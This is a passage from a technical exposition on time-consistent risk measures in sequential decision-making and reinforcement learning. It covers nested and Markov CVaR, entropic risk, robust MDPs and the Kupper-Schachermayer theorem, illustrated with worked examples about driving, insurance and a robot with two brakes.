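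Shapiro and Pichler give an example with the worst-case measure, simplified here. A buyer must order between one and two units of something tomorrow, when the price will be either 1 or 4. If the buyer orders one unit at the high price, the worst-case cost is 4 whatever they order at the low price. A plan to order one unit at the high price and two at the low price is therefore optimal today, because the second unit doesn't change the worst case. If the price is low tomorrow, the plan is no longer optimal, because it costs 2 and ordering one unit would cost 1.

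The same trouble can arise with CVaR applied one step at a time, because CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail. The expectation avoids this problem, because an improvement in any state with positive probability lowers it. So does a weighted average of CVaR and the expectation, however small the weight on the expectation. With a measure that lacks this sensitivity, the agent can solve the problem backwards from the last step and pick an optimal action in every state, including states that do not affect the risk today. Shapiro and Pichler prove that the resulting plan is time consistent if the measure satisfies the recursion and is monotone. According to *Beyond CVaR*, researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning widely adopt consistent measures to get consistent policies, although the measure alone guarantees this only when the optimal policy is unique.

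### A limit

A limit is time consistent if every plan that meets it today also meets the same limit from any later state the plan can reach. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that much of safe reinforcement learning sets limits only from the initial state, so a trained agent can satisfy its specification and still violate the same limit from a state it reaches later.

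Time consistency of the measure works in the opposite direction. Apply order preservation to X and a certain loss d. If ρ_1(X) ≤ d in every state tomorrow, then ρ_0(X) ≤ d today. A consistent measure thus carries a limit backwards, from tomorrow to today. A consistent limit has to carry forwards, from today to tomorrow, and most measures fail to do that:

| Measure | If the plan meets the limit in every state tomorrow, does it meet it today? | If the plan meets the limit today, does it meet it in every state tomorrow? |
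|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation | Yes | No: bankruptcy in the lottery has probability 28% before the draw, 100% after a win |
| Entropic, γ = 0.0001 | Yes | No: driving all winter scores $295 in autumn, $899 after a forecast of a hard winter |
| VaR | Yes | No: the lottery again, since a chance constraint is a limit on VaR |
| CVaR | No: X scores 10 in both states tomorrow and 12.5 today, so it breaks a limit of 11 only today | No: driving all winter scores $3,250 in autumn, $5,500 after a forecast of a hard winter |

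The answer for VaR is "yes", even though VaR is not a time-consistent measure, because the limit VaR ≤ d only requires that the probability of a loss above d be at most α. If that probability is at most α in every state, so is its average. CVaR fails in both directions. Chow and Pavone give an example of the backward failure, in which a cost is unacceptable today although it will be acceptable in every state tomorrow.

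The lottery example shows that a limit can make a problem time inconsistent even when the measure is time consistent. The objective and the limit are both expectations, which satisfy the recursion exactly. Without the limit, the problem is time consistent. The expected satisfaction is 0.1 times the satisfaction after a win plus 0.9 times the satisfaction after a loss, so the person can maximise each term separately. The best choice after a win then depends neither on the odds of winning nor on what would have happened after a loss. The limit requires 0.1p + 0.9q ≤ 30%, where p and q are the probabilities of bankruptcy after a win and after a loss. Whether the person may squander the money after a win therefore depends on q, even though the loss did not happen.

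Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) prove the general version of this in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*. Minimising an expected total cost is time consistent when plans are functions of the current state. The problem generally becomes time inconsistent if one adds a limit on the expected value of some function of the final state, such as a limit on the probability of failure at the end, and re-imposes it at the same level later. They call keeping the same level a naive modelling choice, since a person's view of the constraint may change over time.

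The lottery plan stays optimal after a win if the limit changes in the right way. Saving after a loss gives q = 20%, so the limit on p becomes (30% − 0.9 × 20%)/0.1 = 120%, which does not restrict p. This is why Chong and colleagues say that the plan solves a different problem after the win than before it. They show more generally, for limits on expected averages, that under suitable conditions an optimal plan remains optimal in every state it reaches if the limit is adjusted for what happens in all the other branches.

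A limit removes the conflict if any plan that satisfies it now will also satisfy it in the future. Osogami and Morimura give sufficient conditions on the objective and the constraints for optimal policies to agree across starting states, and this is how Chow and Pavone summarise the condition on a constraint. A limit on the worst case meets it, and so does a limit that must hold along every possible path. Like separate limits in each branch, such limits can be impossible to meet.

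### Changes of plan with other causes

An agent may abandon a plan for reasons that have nothing to do with risk measures. A driver on the same road who only minimises expected cost plans to drive fast in congestion, because driving fast costs 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 on average and driving slowly costs 10. On the way, the driver learns that the probability of the cost of 20 is really 0.5. Driving fast now costs 12 on average, so the driver slows down. An agent that applies CVaR at 0.5 again in congestion also slows down, so an observer who saw only the two cars could not tell the agents apart.

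Solving the problem again from the same state with the original probabilities separates the two cases. The driver who minimises expected cost then goes back to driving fast, so new knowledge about the model caused the change. The CVaR agent still slows down, because its model never changed, and it could have predicted this change of plan before setting out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes a static tail measure as defective because tomorrow's risks can contradict today's "with no new information". In the example with X and Y, the agent does learn whether it is in U or D, but the risk of X is 10 either way.

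An unexpected change does not always require a new model. Carpentier and colleagues consider a manager who plans a fixed list of future quantities for a stock of goods. When an unforeseen disturbance changes the stock, the manager solves the problem again and gets different quantities, which looks like inconsistency. But if the plan is a rule that gives a quantity for every possible level of stock, it already contains the new quantity. A rule does not help when the probabilities turn out to be wrong, because the manager used them to compute it.

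Discounting can also reverse a choice, even without uncertainty. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, repeat an example from Fedus and colleagues in which someone can have $1 at one date or $1.10 one step later. Written as a loss, this becomes a $1 bill that rises to $1.10 if paid a day late. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, a cost t days ahead has weight 1/(1 + t). Twenty days before the bill is due, the discounted cost is 1/21 ≈ 0.048 for paying on time and 1.10/22 = 0.05 for paying late, so the person plans to pay on time. On the due date, the discounted cost is 1 for paying and 1.10/2 = 0.55 for waiting, so the person waits.

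Exponential discounting, with a weight of β^t for some β below 1, does not cause this reversal. Each day of delay multiplies the cost by β, so the person makes the same choice on every date. A hyperbolic discounter measures delay from the current day, much as the agent with the renewed allowance restarts its 10%. Moghimi and colleagues instead measure delay from the original start, by letting the policy depend on the time step. Their agents did better on Atari games than earlier agents that used hyperbolic discounting with a policy that ignored the time step.

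Risk aversion and discounting can also combine to produce a reversal that neither causes alone. Seen from an earlier date, a later loss X counts as βX, where β is now the weight for the whole delay. Its entropic risk is (1/γ) log E[exp(γβX)], which equals β times the entropic risk of X with the smaller parameter γβ. An agent that keeps γ fixed is therefore less averse to distant risks. In the uninsured car example, suppose γ = 0.001 and losses twenty years ahead have a weight of 0.1. Today, the agent values the car's risk at that date at 0.1 × $295 and the $1,000 cost of insurance at 0.1 × $1,000, so it plans not to insure. When the date arrives, the entropic risk is $4,718, and the agent buys the insurance. An agent that minimises expected loss compares $237.50 with $1,000 at both dates and never buys it.

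## Nested and Markov risk measures

CVaR applied to a whole episode does not satisfy the recursion ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)), so an agent that applies it again later may abandon its plan. The standard fix is to define the risk measure by this recursion. The designer chooses only how to measure risk one step ahead, then computes the risk over longer horizons by working backwards from the end of the episode. The result is a nested risk measure, sometimes called iterated or recursive.

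### Judging one step at a time

A one-step conditional risk measure ρ_t assigns a risk at time t to a loss that the agent will know at time t + 1. It must be monotone and assign zero risk to a loss of zero, and adding an amount known at time t to the loss must change the risk by that amount. CVaR meets these conditions if it is computed with probabilities conditional on what the agent knows at time t.

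*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives a two-step example. A journey takes 10 units of time in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9, and a uniformly distributed time between 20 and 80 in busy traffic. The traveller learns the state of the traffic just before leaving, when the CVaR of the travel time at level 0.5 is 10 in normal traffic and 65 in busy traffic. The day before, this CVaR is still uncertain, and its own CVaR at level 0.5 is (0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 21. The CVaR of the travel time calculated in one step is 18, because the worst half of all journeys then includes every busy one, and those average 50 rather than 65.

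For an episode with costs Z_t, …, Z_T, the same operation runs from the last step to the first:

ρ_{t,T}(Z_t, …, Z_T) = Z_t + ρ_t(Z_{t+1} + ρ_{t+1}(Z_{t+2} + … + ρ_{T−1}(Z_T) … )).

Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, interpret the risk at time t as a charge that the agent would be willing to bear then in place of the remaining costs. On this reading, a nested risk measure replaces everything after tomorrow with a single charge that depends on tomorrow's state, then evaluates the risk of that charge today.

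Any measure built this way is time consistent, because it satisfies the recursion by construction and each ρ_t is monotone.

The converse also holds, so a designer who wants time consistency must use this form. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems*, state the full theorem, which Ruszczyński had proved earlier. A dynamic risk measure is translation invariant and time consistent if and only if it is a composition of monotone one-step measures that give zero to a loss of zero. The one-step measure in a consistent measure is the risk today of paying some amount V tomorrow and nothing at any other time. The rest of the proof derives the recursion from equality preservation.

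The theorem allows almost any one-step measure. The designer can use CVaR at every step, make its level stricter at some steps than at others, or even use VaR, which is not convex. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, see this freedom as a burden because someone must choose a one-step measure for every period and state. They cite earlier authors who argue that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify. An episode CVaR of $3,250 at level 0.05 means that the average loss in the worst 5% of winters is $3,250. A nested CVaR over twelve weeks takes tail averages of tail averages, twelve levels deep, and in general it is not the average loss over any identifiable set of winters.

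### Letting the state stand for the past

So far, the one-step measure ρ_t may depend on everything that has happened up to time t. The commuter might use CVaR at 0.05 in an ordinary winter and at 0.01 after a near miss. This rule is time consistent, but Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, say that allowing this dependence on the full history has little value in most practical cases and makes the optimisation intractable.

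Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a decision process, computes one value for each state and time, working backwards from the end. If the risk of driving on an icy Monday in week seven depends on the six weeks before it, one value for "week seven, icy" is not enough. Even if the commuter tracks only whether the roads were icy each week, a twelve-week winter has 24 combinations of week and road condition but 8,190 possible histories.

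Ruszczyński dealt with this in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), which introduced the Markov risk measure. This is a nested risk measure whose one-step evaluations depend on the past only through the current state. Let x be the current state, u the action, x′ the next state and Q(x, u) the probability distribution of x′. The one-step risk then has the form

σ(V(x′), x, Q(x, u)),

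where V(x′) is the value of the next state and σ is a coherent risk measure of V(x′). The commuter's rule about near misses becomes Markov if the state also records whether there has been one, which doubles the number of states at most.

The optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation in which σ takes the place of the expectation:

V(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + σ(V(x′), x, Q(x, u)) },

where c(x, u) is the cost of the current step. With a finite horizon, V on the left belongs to time t and V on the right to time t + 1. The agent begins with the last step, where it minimises c alone, and works backwards. If σ is the expectation, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

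The equation is valid because σ is monotone. For any current action, lowering the value of a next state never raises the risk, so the agent can find the best continuation from each next state, independently of the other branches, before it chooses the current action. Fan and Ruszczyński prove that, under some continuity conditions, the Markov policy found in this way does at least as well as any deterministic policy that uses the whole history. Under a static measure such as episode CVaR, by contrast, the best policy may need to depend on past costs.

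For a process that never ends, Ruszczyński multiplies future risk by a discount factor β below 1, and the equation becomes V(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + βσ(V(x′), x, Q(x, u)) }. An agent can solve it by value iteration, which starts from any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Because σ is monotone and translation invariant, an error of at most ε in V changes σ by at most ε, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. Osogami shows that dynamic programming also works for iterated measures of discounted total cost if the one-step measures are monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Positive homogeneity means that ρ(βX) = βρ(X), so the agent gets the same result whether it discounts before or after measuring the risk. This removes the reversal that discounting caused for the entropic measure, where a person planned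 not to insure a car and then did. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) extends the theory to continuous states and actions and to costs without an upper bound.

### The congested road again

The driver whose re-planning broke an episode limit of 9 can apply CVaR with level 0.5 at each of the two steps. The driver learns the traffic at the first step and the cost of the drive at the second.

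The calculation starts from the end. On a clear road, CVaR is 5 for driving slowly and 6 for driving fast, so the value of that state is 5. In congestion, CVaR is 10 for driving slowly and 12 for driving fast, so the value is 10. Before the driver knows the traffic, each state has probability 0.5, so the worse half of the outcomes is congestion. The value at the start is therefore 10, and the best plan is to drive slowly in both states.

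| If clear | If congested | Value if clear | Value if congested | Nested CVaR | Episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| fast | fast | 6 | 12 | 12 | 9.5 |
| fast | slow | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| slow | fast | 5 | 12 | 12 | 8.75 |

A driver who minimises the nested measure has no reason to change speed after seeing the traffic, because the plan already used the comparison of 10 with 12 that the driver makes in congestion. But nesting changes the problem, and no plan can meet a nested limit of 9 because the lowest achievable value is 10. The only plan that met the episode limit, slow on a clear road and fast in congestion, has a nested value of 12, which ties for the worst. If the designer raises the nested limit to 10, the two plans that meet it both have an episode CVaR of 10, which breaks the original limit.

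A nested limit that holds today can still fail in a later state, because time consistency guarantees only that a limit met in every state tomorrow is also met today. Suppose the probability of congestion is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Driving slowly in both cases then has a nested CVaR of (0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 5)/0.5 = 7.5, which is within a limit of 9. But if the road turns out to be congested, the lowest possible value is 10, so neither speed meets the limit of 9 if the driver applies it again. Chow and Pavone therefore give each later state its own threshold.

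### Plans that tie at the start

The nested measure is time consistent, but a plan that is optimal under it can still be time inconsistent. In the table, the plan to drive fast on a clear road and slowly in congestion is optimal because it ties for the best nested score. If the road is clear, though, the plan has a CVaR of 6, compared with 5 for driving slowly, so a driver who re-plans there will abandon it.

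This happens because CVaR is not strictly monotone. A risk measure is strictly monotone if lowering a loss on a set of outcomes with positive probability, without raising it on any other, always lowers the risk. The expectation and the entropic measure have this property, but CVaR at a level below 1 and the worst-case measure do not. In the road example, the clear branch lies outside the worse half of outcomes, so its cost does not affect the risk computed at the start as long as it stays below 10.

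*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* credits this caveat to Shapiro and Ugurlu (2016) and to Shapiro and Xin (2020), who studied inventory problems. The caveat covers more than accidental ties. With CVaR at 0.05, the value of a state depends only on the worst 5% of the outcomes that can follow it. An agent can act badly in the other 95% of cases without worsening its score at the start, as long as its mistakes do not push those cases into the worst 5%.

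Solving backwards avoids such plans, and so does giving the expectation a small weight. If the driver uses 0.9 times CVaR plus 0.1 times the expectation at each step, always driving slowly scores 9.75, and the plan that tied with it under pure CVaR scores 9.79. Under pure CVaR, a method that searches over whole plans and compares only their initial scores can still choose such a plan.

### An adversary at every step

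If the one-step measures are coherent, each of them is a largest expected loss over a set of alternative probabilities, so the Bellman equation becomes

V(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + max over q in U(x, u) of Σ q(x′) V(x′) },

where U(x, u) is the set of distributions that an imaginary adversary may substitute for Q(x, u). The agent picks an action, the adversary picks the least favourable distribution in the set, and the next state follows. Then both choose again.

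With CVaR at 0.5, the adversary on the road can at most double any probability. It first raises the probability of congestion from 0.5 to 1. If the driver then goes fast, it raises the probability of a cost of 20 from 0.25 to 0.5. The expected cost is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, which is the nested score. Together, the two changes raise the probability of a cost of 20 from 0.125 to 0.5, a factor of 4.

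Episode CVaR at 0.5 also has an adversary, but its cap of a factor of 2 applies to the whole drive. It can raise the probability of paying 20 only to 0.25, which leaves 0.75 on the clear-road cost of 5 and gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75. Evaluating the rest of a drive from congestion therefore requires knowing how much of the cap the adversary already used to make congestion more likely. The nested adversary's cap resets at every step, so the agent can re-plan from the current state alone.

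Robust Markov decision processes are decision processes in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent prepares for the worst case. Coache and Jaimungal credit Osogami and, separately, Bäuerle and Glauner with connecting them to Markov risk measures. The connection gives nested scores a meaning that they otherwise lack. If the designer's model is wrong, but no true transition probability is more than 1/α times the modelled one, then the true expected total cost of a policy is at most its nested CVaR. This guarantee is useful for a robot whose model may be wrong in a different way at each step, but nested CVaR is an odd way to express a dislike of rare bad episodes when the model is right.

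For risk measures that are convex but not positively homogeneous, the adversary incurs a penalty for each distortion. With the entropic measure, the penalty is the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the original, divided by γ.

### Comparing policies that change the odds

The definition of time consistency compares two losses state by state. This comparison is awkward when the agent's actions change the probabilities of the states. Suppose a crash is rare at one speed and common at another, but causes the same loss at both. The two losses are then identical in every state, and only the probability of a crash differs.

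Fan and Ruszczyński therefore propose a stricter condition, stochastic conditional time consistency. If two policies have the same cost now, and for every threshold the first is no more likely than the second to have a risk above that threshold tomorrow, then the first must be no riskier today. They prove that a translation-invariant measure meets this condition exactly when its one-step evaluations are monotone in the same sense. That is, if one distribution of next-state values is no more likely than another to exceed any threshold, it never gets a higher risk. The one-step evaluations are therefore law invariant, so the policy affects them only through the transition probabilities and the values of the next states, and a single σ works for all policies. Ruszczyński had assumed this form in his earlier work, and Fan and Ruszczyński say that construction appeared "somewhat arbitrary".

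The condition rules out the coherent measure that returns the loss in one chosen state. In the paper's example, states 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. One loss is 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and another is 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The first is never more likely than the second to exceed a given threshold, but the measure that returns the loss in state 1 ranks it as riskier. An agent using this measure would see no benefit in making state 1 less likely. CVaR and the entropic measure satisfy the condition, and their parameters may vary with the time and the state, so a driver can use a smaller CVaR level α on ice than on a dry road.

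The agent might also choose its action at random. This never improves an expected total, which is then just an average of the expected totals for the individual actions. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, show that with risk measures a randomised policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one. Their models are undiscounted and concern processes that eventually stop, such as the wait for an organ transplant. Whether randomising can help depends on the measure. The CVaR of a mixture of two gambles is never below the same mixture of their CVaRs, so a driver with nested CVaR gains nothing by randomising. In congestion, a fair coin toss between the two speeds has a CVaR of 12.5, which is worse than either speed alone.

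### Averaging the risk of each stage

Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2015), in *Risk aversion in multistage stochastic programming*, accept the case for consistency but find nesting inconvenient for algorithms. They develop a class of measures that Pflug and Ruszczyński proposed in 2005, and call them expected conditional risk measures. At each stage, the agent measures the risk of that stage's cost alone, given what it knows just before the cost arrives. The overall risk is the expected sum of these stage risks.

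A nested measure can also use a one-step rule that applies CVaR to the next cost and the expectation to everything after it. This measure is easier to compute than nested CVaR because of the minimisation formula for CVaR. At each stage the agent chooses a number τ before it sees the cost Z, and then counts τ + (Z − τ)+/α in place of Z. The whole problem becomes an ordinary minimisation of an expected total, with one extra decision per stage. In nested CVaR, the (·)+ at each stage encloses all later costs, including their (·)+ terms. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli solved a pension fund problem using the simpler measure and standard software for expected costs.

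The sum of stage risks can miss a loss that builds up over many stages. Osogami describes a payment plan that costs nothing with probability 0.9525 and otherwise costs $1,000 a day for 20 days. The first day reveals which it is. Nested CVaR and episode CVaR at 0.05 are both 0.0475 × 20,000/0.05 = $19,000. The sum of stage risks counts $950 for the first day, when the cost is still uncertain. From the second day on, each cost is known in advance, so the measure counts only its average of $47.50, and the total is $1,852.50. On the congested road, always driving slowly has an average stage risk of 7.5 but an episode CVaR of 10, so an agent could meet a limit of 9 on this measure while its episode CVaR exceeds 9. The measure suits a decision maker who worries about each period's bill, such as, perhaps, a pension sponsor who has to find the money every year.

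### Learning a nested measure from samples

The Bellman equation assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, but in reinforcement learning it has only samples. Nested risk is harder to estimate from samples than an expected total. To learn an expectation, the agent can observe one next state, treat its value as an estimate, and let the errors average out. This does not work for CVaR, because one sample carries no information about the tail. In congestion, a driver who goes fast observes either 4 or 20. These observations average 8, but the CVaR is 12.

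The direct solution is to simulate many next states from every state the agent visits. Tamar and colleagues assume that a simulator can do this. They derive a formula for how the nested risk changes with the policy's parameters, and use it in an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates the risk from each state and an actor adjusts the policy to lower it. Coache and Jaimungal extend the approach from coherent to convex one-step measures, and to episodes of fixed length in which the policy may depend on the time. They train neural networks to trade on price differences, hedge options, and steer a robot around obstacles. But simulating new next states at every point of every episode takes a lot of computation. Hedging an option daily for a year, for example, involves about 250 such points on each simulated path.

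*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* changes the risk measure so that small samples are enough to estimate it. The agent draws a fixed number N of next states, often just two, and the one-step risk is defined as the expected result of applying a simple measure, such as the maximum, to such a batch. In congestion, the larger of two draws for driving fast is 20 with probability 0.4375, so the risk is 0.4375 × 20 + 0.5625 × 4 = 11, between the expectation of 8 and the CVaR of 12. This measure is coherent, and every batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The paper proves a bound on regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over all its episodes. The bound contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps, which is 2,048 for N = 2 and twelve steps. Learning may be faster than this upper bound implies,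 but the bound does not guarantee it for long episodes.

Another approach keeps CVaR and looks for an error score that the agent can minimise from single samples. The mean minimises expected squared error, so a network trained on squared error learns means without seeing two outcomes from the same state. Statisticians call a quantity with this property elicitable. CVaR alone is not elicitable, but VaR and CVaR together are. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, train one network for VaR and another for the amount by which CVaR exceeds it, without repeated simulation. Many scores are valid in theory, but the choice affects training. Scores that respond strongly to the tail were the most accurate when there were enough extreme samples, and flatter scores were more stable when there were few. Training also failed to converge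 unless the algorithm added a constant to the estimated values, which moves them to a region where the score is better behaved. Because CVaR is translation invariant, adding the constant does not change which policy is best.

Zhang and Godin tested the method on an option whose payoff depends on several assets, with daily trading for a year. They compared a policy trained on nested CVaR with one trained on the CVaR of the final result. The second policy was better at limiting risk at the end of the year, as it was trained to do. Over shorter horizons, the nested policy had consistently lower risk. Its risk fell steadily as the option approached expiry, while the other policy's risk rose. The nested policy may well suit a trader who has to report the position's risk every month, but not one whom the firm judges only on the final result.

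Zhang and Godin also overlook ties between policies in their theory. They define the target as any policy with the lowest nested risk at the start, and state that it remains optimal at every later stage. This is not always true for nested CVaR, as the example of the driver who speeds on the clear road shows.

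## What a time-consistent risk measure cannot express

As the congested road example showed, nested CVaR imposes a different limit from the episode limit the designer wanted. No other one-step measure, when nested, gives the episode CVaR exactly either. This follows from the theorem that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the final loss, very few are time-consistent.

### Two brakes

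A robot has a main brake and a backup. It crashes, with a loss of 1, only if the main brake fails at the first step and the backup fails at the second. The failures are independent and each has probability 0.05, so it crashes with probability 0.0025, or in one episode in 400.

Nested CVaR at level 0.05 is calculated backward from the end. If the main brake has failed, the backup fails with probability 0.05, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all crashes and the CVaR is 1. If the main brake has held, the CVaR is 0. At the start, the robot faces a value of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR is again 1, the same as for a certain crash.

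If the robot applies both brakes at once, the same 0.0025 chance of a crash resolves in a single step. The score is that probability divided by the level, 0.0025/0.05 = 0.05.

| Robot | Probability of a crash | Episode CVaR | Nested CVaR | Entropic, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main brake only | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.223 |
| Two brakes, one after the other | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.016 |
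| Two brakes at once | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The backup brake lowers the episode CVaR from 1 to 0.05, but it does not lower the nested CVaR when the brakes act one after the other. The imaginary adversary behind nested CVaR can multiply a probability by 20 at each step, or by 400 over the two steps. Under a nested limit of 0.5, this robot would fail, while a robot that crashes with probability 2% in a single step would pass, even though it is eight times as likely to crash. The entropic measure gives the robot with two brakes the same score whether the brakes act together or one after the other.

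### The theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the entropic measure is the only one that can do this and also be time consistent. They consider a dynamic risk measure that is monotone, translation invariant and normalised, which means that a loss of zero has zero risk. They add three conditions:

- Time consistency: the measure satisfies the recursion, so ρ_0(X) = ρ_0(ρ_t(X)) for every time t.
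- Relevance: a loss that is never negative, and is positive with some positive probability, has positive risk at the start.
- Law invariance at the start: ρ_0(X) depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss X.

Then there is a single number γ such that, at every time t,

ρ_t(X) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γX) | information at t].

Setting γ = 0 gives the expectation, and γ = ∞ gives the worst case. Negative values are possible, but they reward risk and make the measure non-convex. If the designer also wants coherence, only the expectation and the worst case remain, because the entropic measures in between do not scale in proportion to the loss.

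The theorem does not require the later measures ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on to be law-invariant. Their form follows from the condition on ρ_0. Relevance is a mild requirement, since every convex law-invariant measure has it, including CVaR. VaR does not have it, because at level 0.05 it gives zero risk to a loss that occurs 4% of the time. Relevance also excludes the best-case measure, which equals the smallest possible loss.

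The theorem also assumes that each step brings enough new randomness to produce an event of any probability. A single decision process with a handful of outcomes may not meet this assumption, and a designer could sometimes find other time-consistent measures for it. But those measures would work only for that process, and a designer usually wants one rule for many processes.

### Why only the exponential survives

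Kupper and Schachermayer's proof approximates any loss by a random walk stopped at a suitable time, which takes an unlimited number of steps. Beiglböck and colleagues found a shorter proof that needs only two steps, so the restriction applies even to an agent that learns something only once before the episode ends.

Their proof first shows that if a lottery's outcome is independent of what the agent learns tomorrow, its risk tomorrow must be the same in every state and equal to its risk today. Suppose instead that its risk tomorrow were at least 6 in some states and at most 4 in others. Choose two events of equal probability, A from the first group of states and B from the second. Let one loss equal the lottery minus 4 if A happens and zero otherwise, and define a second loss the same way using B. The two losses have the same distribution, so they must have the same risk today. But the first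 has a risk tomorrow of at least 2 on A and zero elsewhere, so by relevance its risk today is positive. The second has a risk tomorrow of at most zero everywhere, so its risk today is at most zero. This contradiction excludes, for example, the commuter who applies a stricter level after a near miss.

An agent can therefore replace a sub-lottery with its certain equivalent, the fixed loss that has the same risk. Suppose tomorrow's state decides which of several lotteries the agent will play. Each lottery has the same risk tomorrow as it has today, so by the recursion, replacing each one with its certain equivalent leaves the overall risk unchanged. Because ρ_0 depends only on the distribution, the replacement is valid for every loss with the same overall distribution, regardless of when the uncertainty resolves. CVaR does not allow this replacement. At level 0.05, a 5% chance of losing 1 has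 a certain equivalent of 1, so in the example with two brakes the replacement turns a 0.25% chance of a crash into a 5% chance.

The replacement rule forces the measure into the form of an expected utility. In the uninsured-car example, the commuter loses $2,500 with probability 7.5% and $10,000 with probability 0.5%. Suppose that, for this commuter, losing $2,500 for certain is as risky as a 16.5% chance of losing $10,000. Replace the smaller loss by that chance, and the car becomes a single gamble: a loss of $10,000 with probability 0.075 × 16.5% + 0.5% = 1.74%. Any other loss between zero and $10,000 has an equivalent chance too. Call it u(x) for a certain loss of x. Then every uncertain loss X reduces to one probability, E[u(X)], and its risk is the certain loss with the same equivalent chance:

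ρ_0(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti proved a version of this representation for averages long before anyone applied it to dynamic risk. The one exception is when some probability of a loss below 1 is already as bad as certainty, because the replacement rule then extends this to every positive probability. CVaR at 0.05 treats a 5% chance of a loss as a certain loss, so under the rule a 5% chance of a 5% chance would also have to count as certain, and so would any smaller chance. Any measure that treats a probability below 1 as certain and obeys the rule is the worst case.

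The last step uses translation invariance, which requires that adding a fixed amount m to every outcome raises the risk by exactly m. Most functions u don't satisfy this. With u(x) = x², a fair gamble between losses of 0 and 10 has a certain equivalent of √50 = 7.07. Adding 10 to both outcomes raises it to √250 = 15.81, an increase of only 8.74. For the increase to always equal m, u(x + m) must equal a(m)u(x) + b(m), where a and b depend only on m. Adding m and then n must have the same effect as adding m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m)a(n). Either a is always 1, in which case u is linear and the risk is the expectation, or a(m) = exp(γm), in which case u is exponential and the risk is entropic. The 16.5% above comes from the exponential u with γ = 0.0001. Under the same u, the car's 1.74% converts back to $295, its entropic risk.

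Kupper and Schachermayer note that Gerber had earlier reached the same two functions for insurance premiums. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) proves a continuous-time version of the theorem for losses driven by Brownian motion, under additional regularity conditions.

Giving up translation invariance allows more time-consistent measures. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under some continuity conditions, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) is then time-consistent for any strictly increasing u. Bensaid and colleagues find a still larger family in which u changes with time. But the measure is no longer an amount of money that would cover the risk, since a guaranteed extra loss of $1,000 may raise it by more or less than $1,000. The larger family does not contain CVaR either. A limit u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) ≤ d is the same as E[u(X)] ≤ u(d), a limit on the expectation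 of one fixed function of the total loss. Apart from the worst case, every time-consistent, law-invariant and relevant measure gives a limit of this kind.

### No nested version of an episode CVaR limit

Episode CVaR at any level strictly between 0 and 1 is relevant and law invariant but not entropic, so no choice of risk measures at later times can make it time consistent. In particular, no nested composition of law-invariant steps reproduces it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* shows that a static measure equals a composition of law-invariant coherent conditional measures only if it is the expectation or the worst case.

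Requiring a nested measure R to agree with CVaR only on which losses meet one particular limit c still forces the two measures to be equal. Take any loss X and add the constant that brings its CVaR to exactly c. The new loss meets the CVaR limit, but adding any more would break it. The same must hold for R, so R also gives the new loss a value of c. Both measures are translation invariant, so subtracting the constant shows that they give X the same value.

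CVaR also violates a weaker form of time consistency, which requires that a loss acceptable in every state tomorrow is acceptable today, and that a loss unacceptable in every state tomorrow is unacceptable today. In the earlier example, CVaR breaks this rule by scoring a loss at 10 in both states tomorrow and 12.5 today. Weber studied convex law-invariant measures under this rule and, according to Kupper and Schachermayer, showed that the initial measure must be a shortfall risk measure. This is the smallest amount m for which E[ℓ(X − m)] stays within a fixed bound, where ℓ is an increasing function that penalises losses. Bensaid and colleagues prove that shortfall measures satisfy the full recursion only if ℓ is linear or exponential.

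### Letting the risk depend on when the agent learns

Beiglböck and colleagues question the condition that ρ_0 depends only on the distribution of the final loss. Two losses can have the same distribution even if the agent learns one outcome early and the other late. They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, which requires two losses to have the same risk only if information about them also arrives in the same way.

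In the example of the robot with two brakes, if both brakes act at the second step, the agent is certain to believe tomorrow that the probability of a crash is 0.25%. If both act at the first step, its belief tomorrow will be either 100% or 0%. If they act one after the other, its belief will be either 5% or 0%. The distribution of tomorrow's beliefs differs across the three cases, even though the distribution of the final loss is the same. With more steps, the adapted law of a loss also contains the distribution of beliefs about later beliefs, and so on back to the start.

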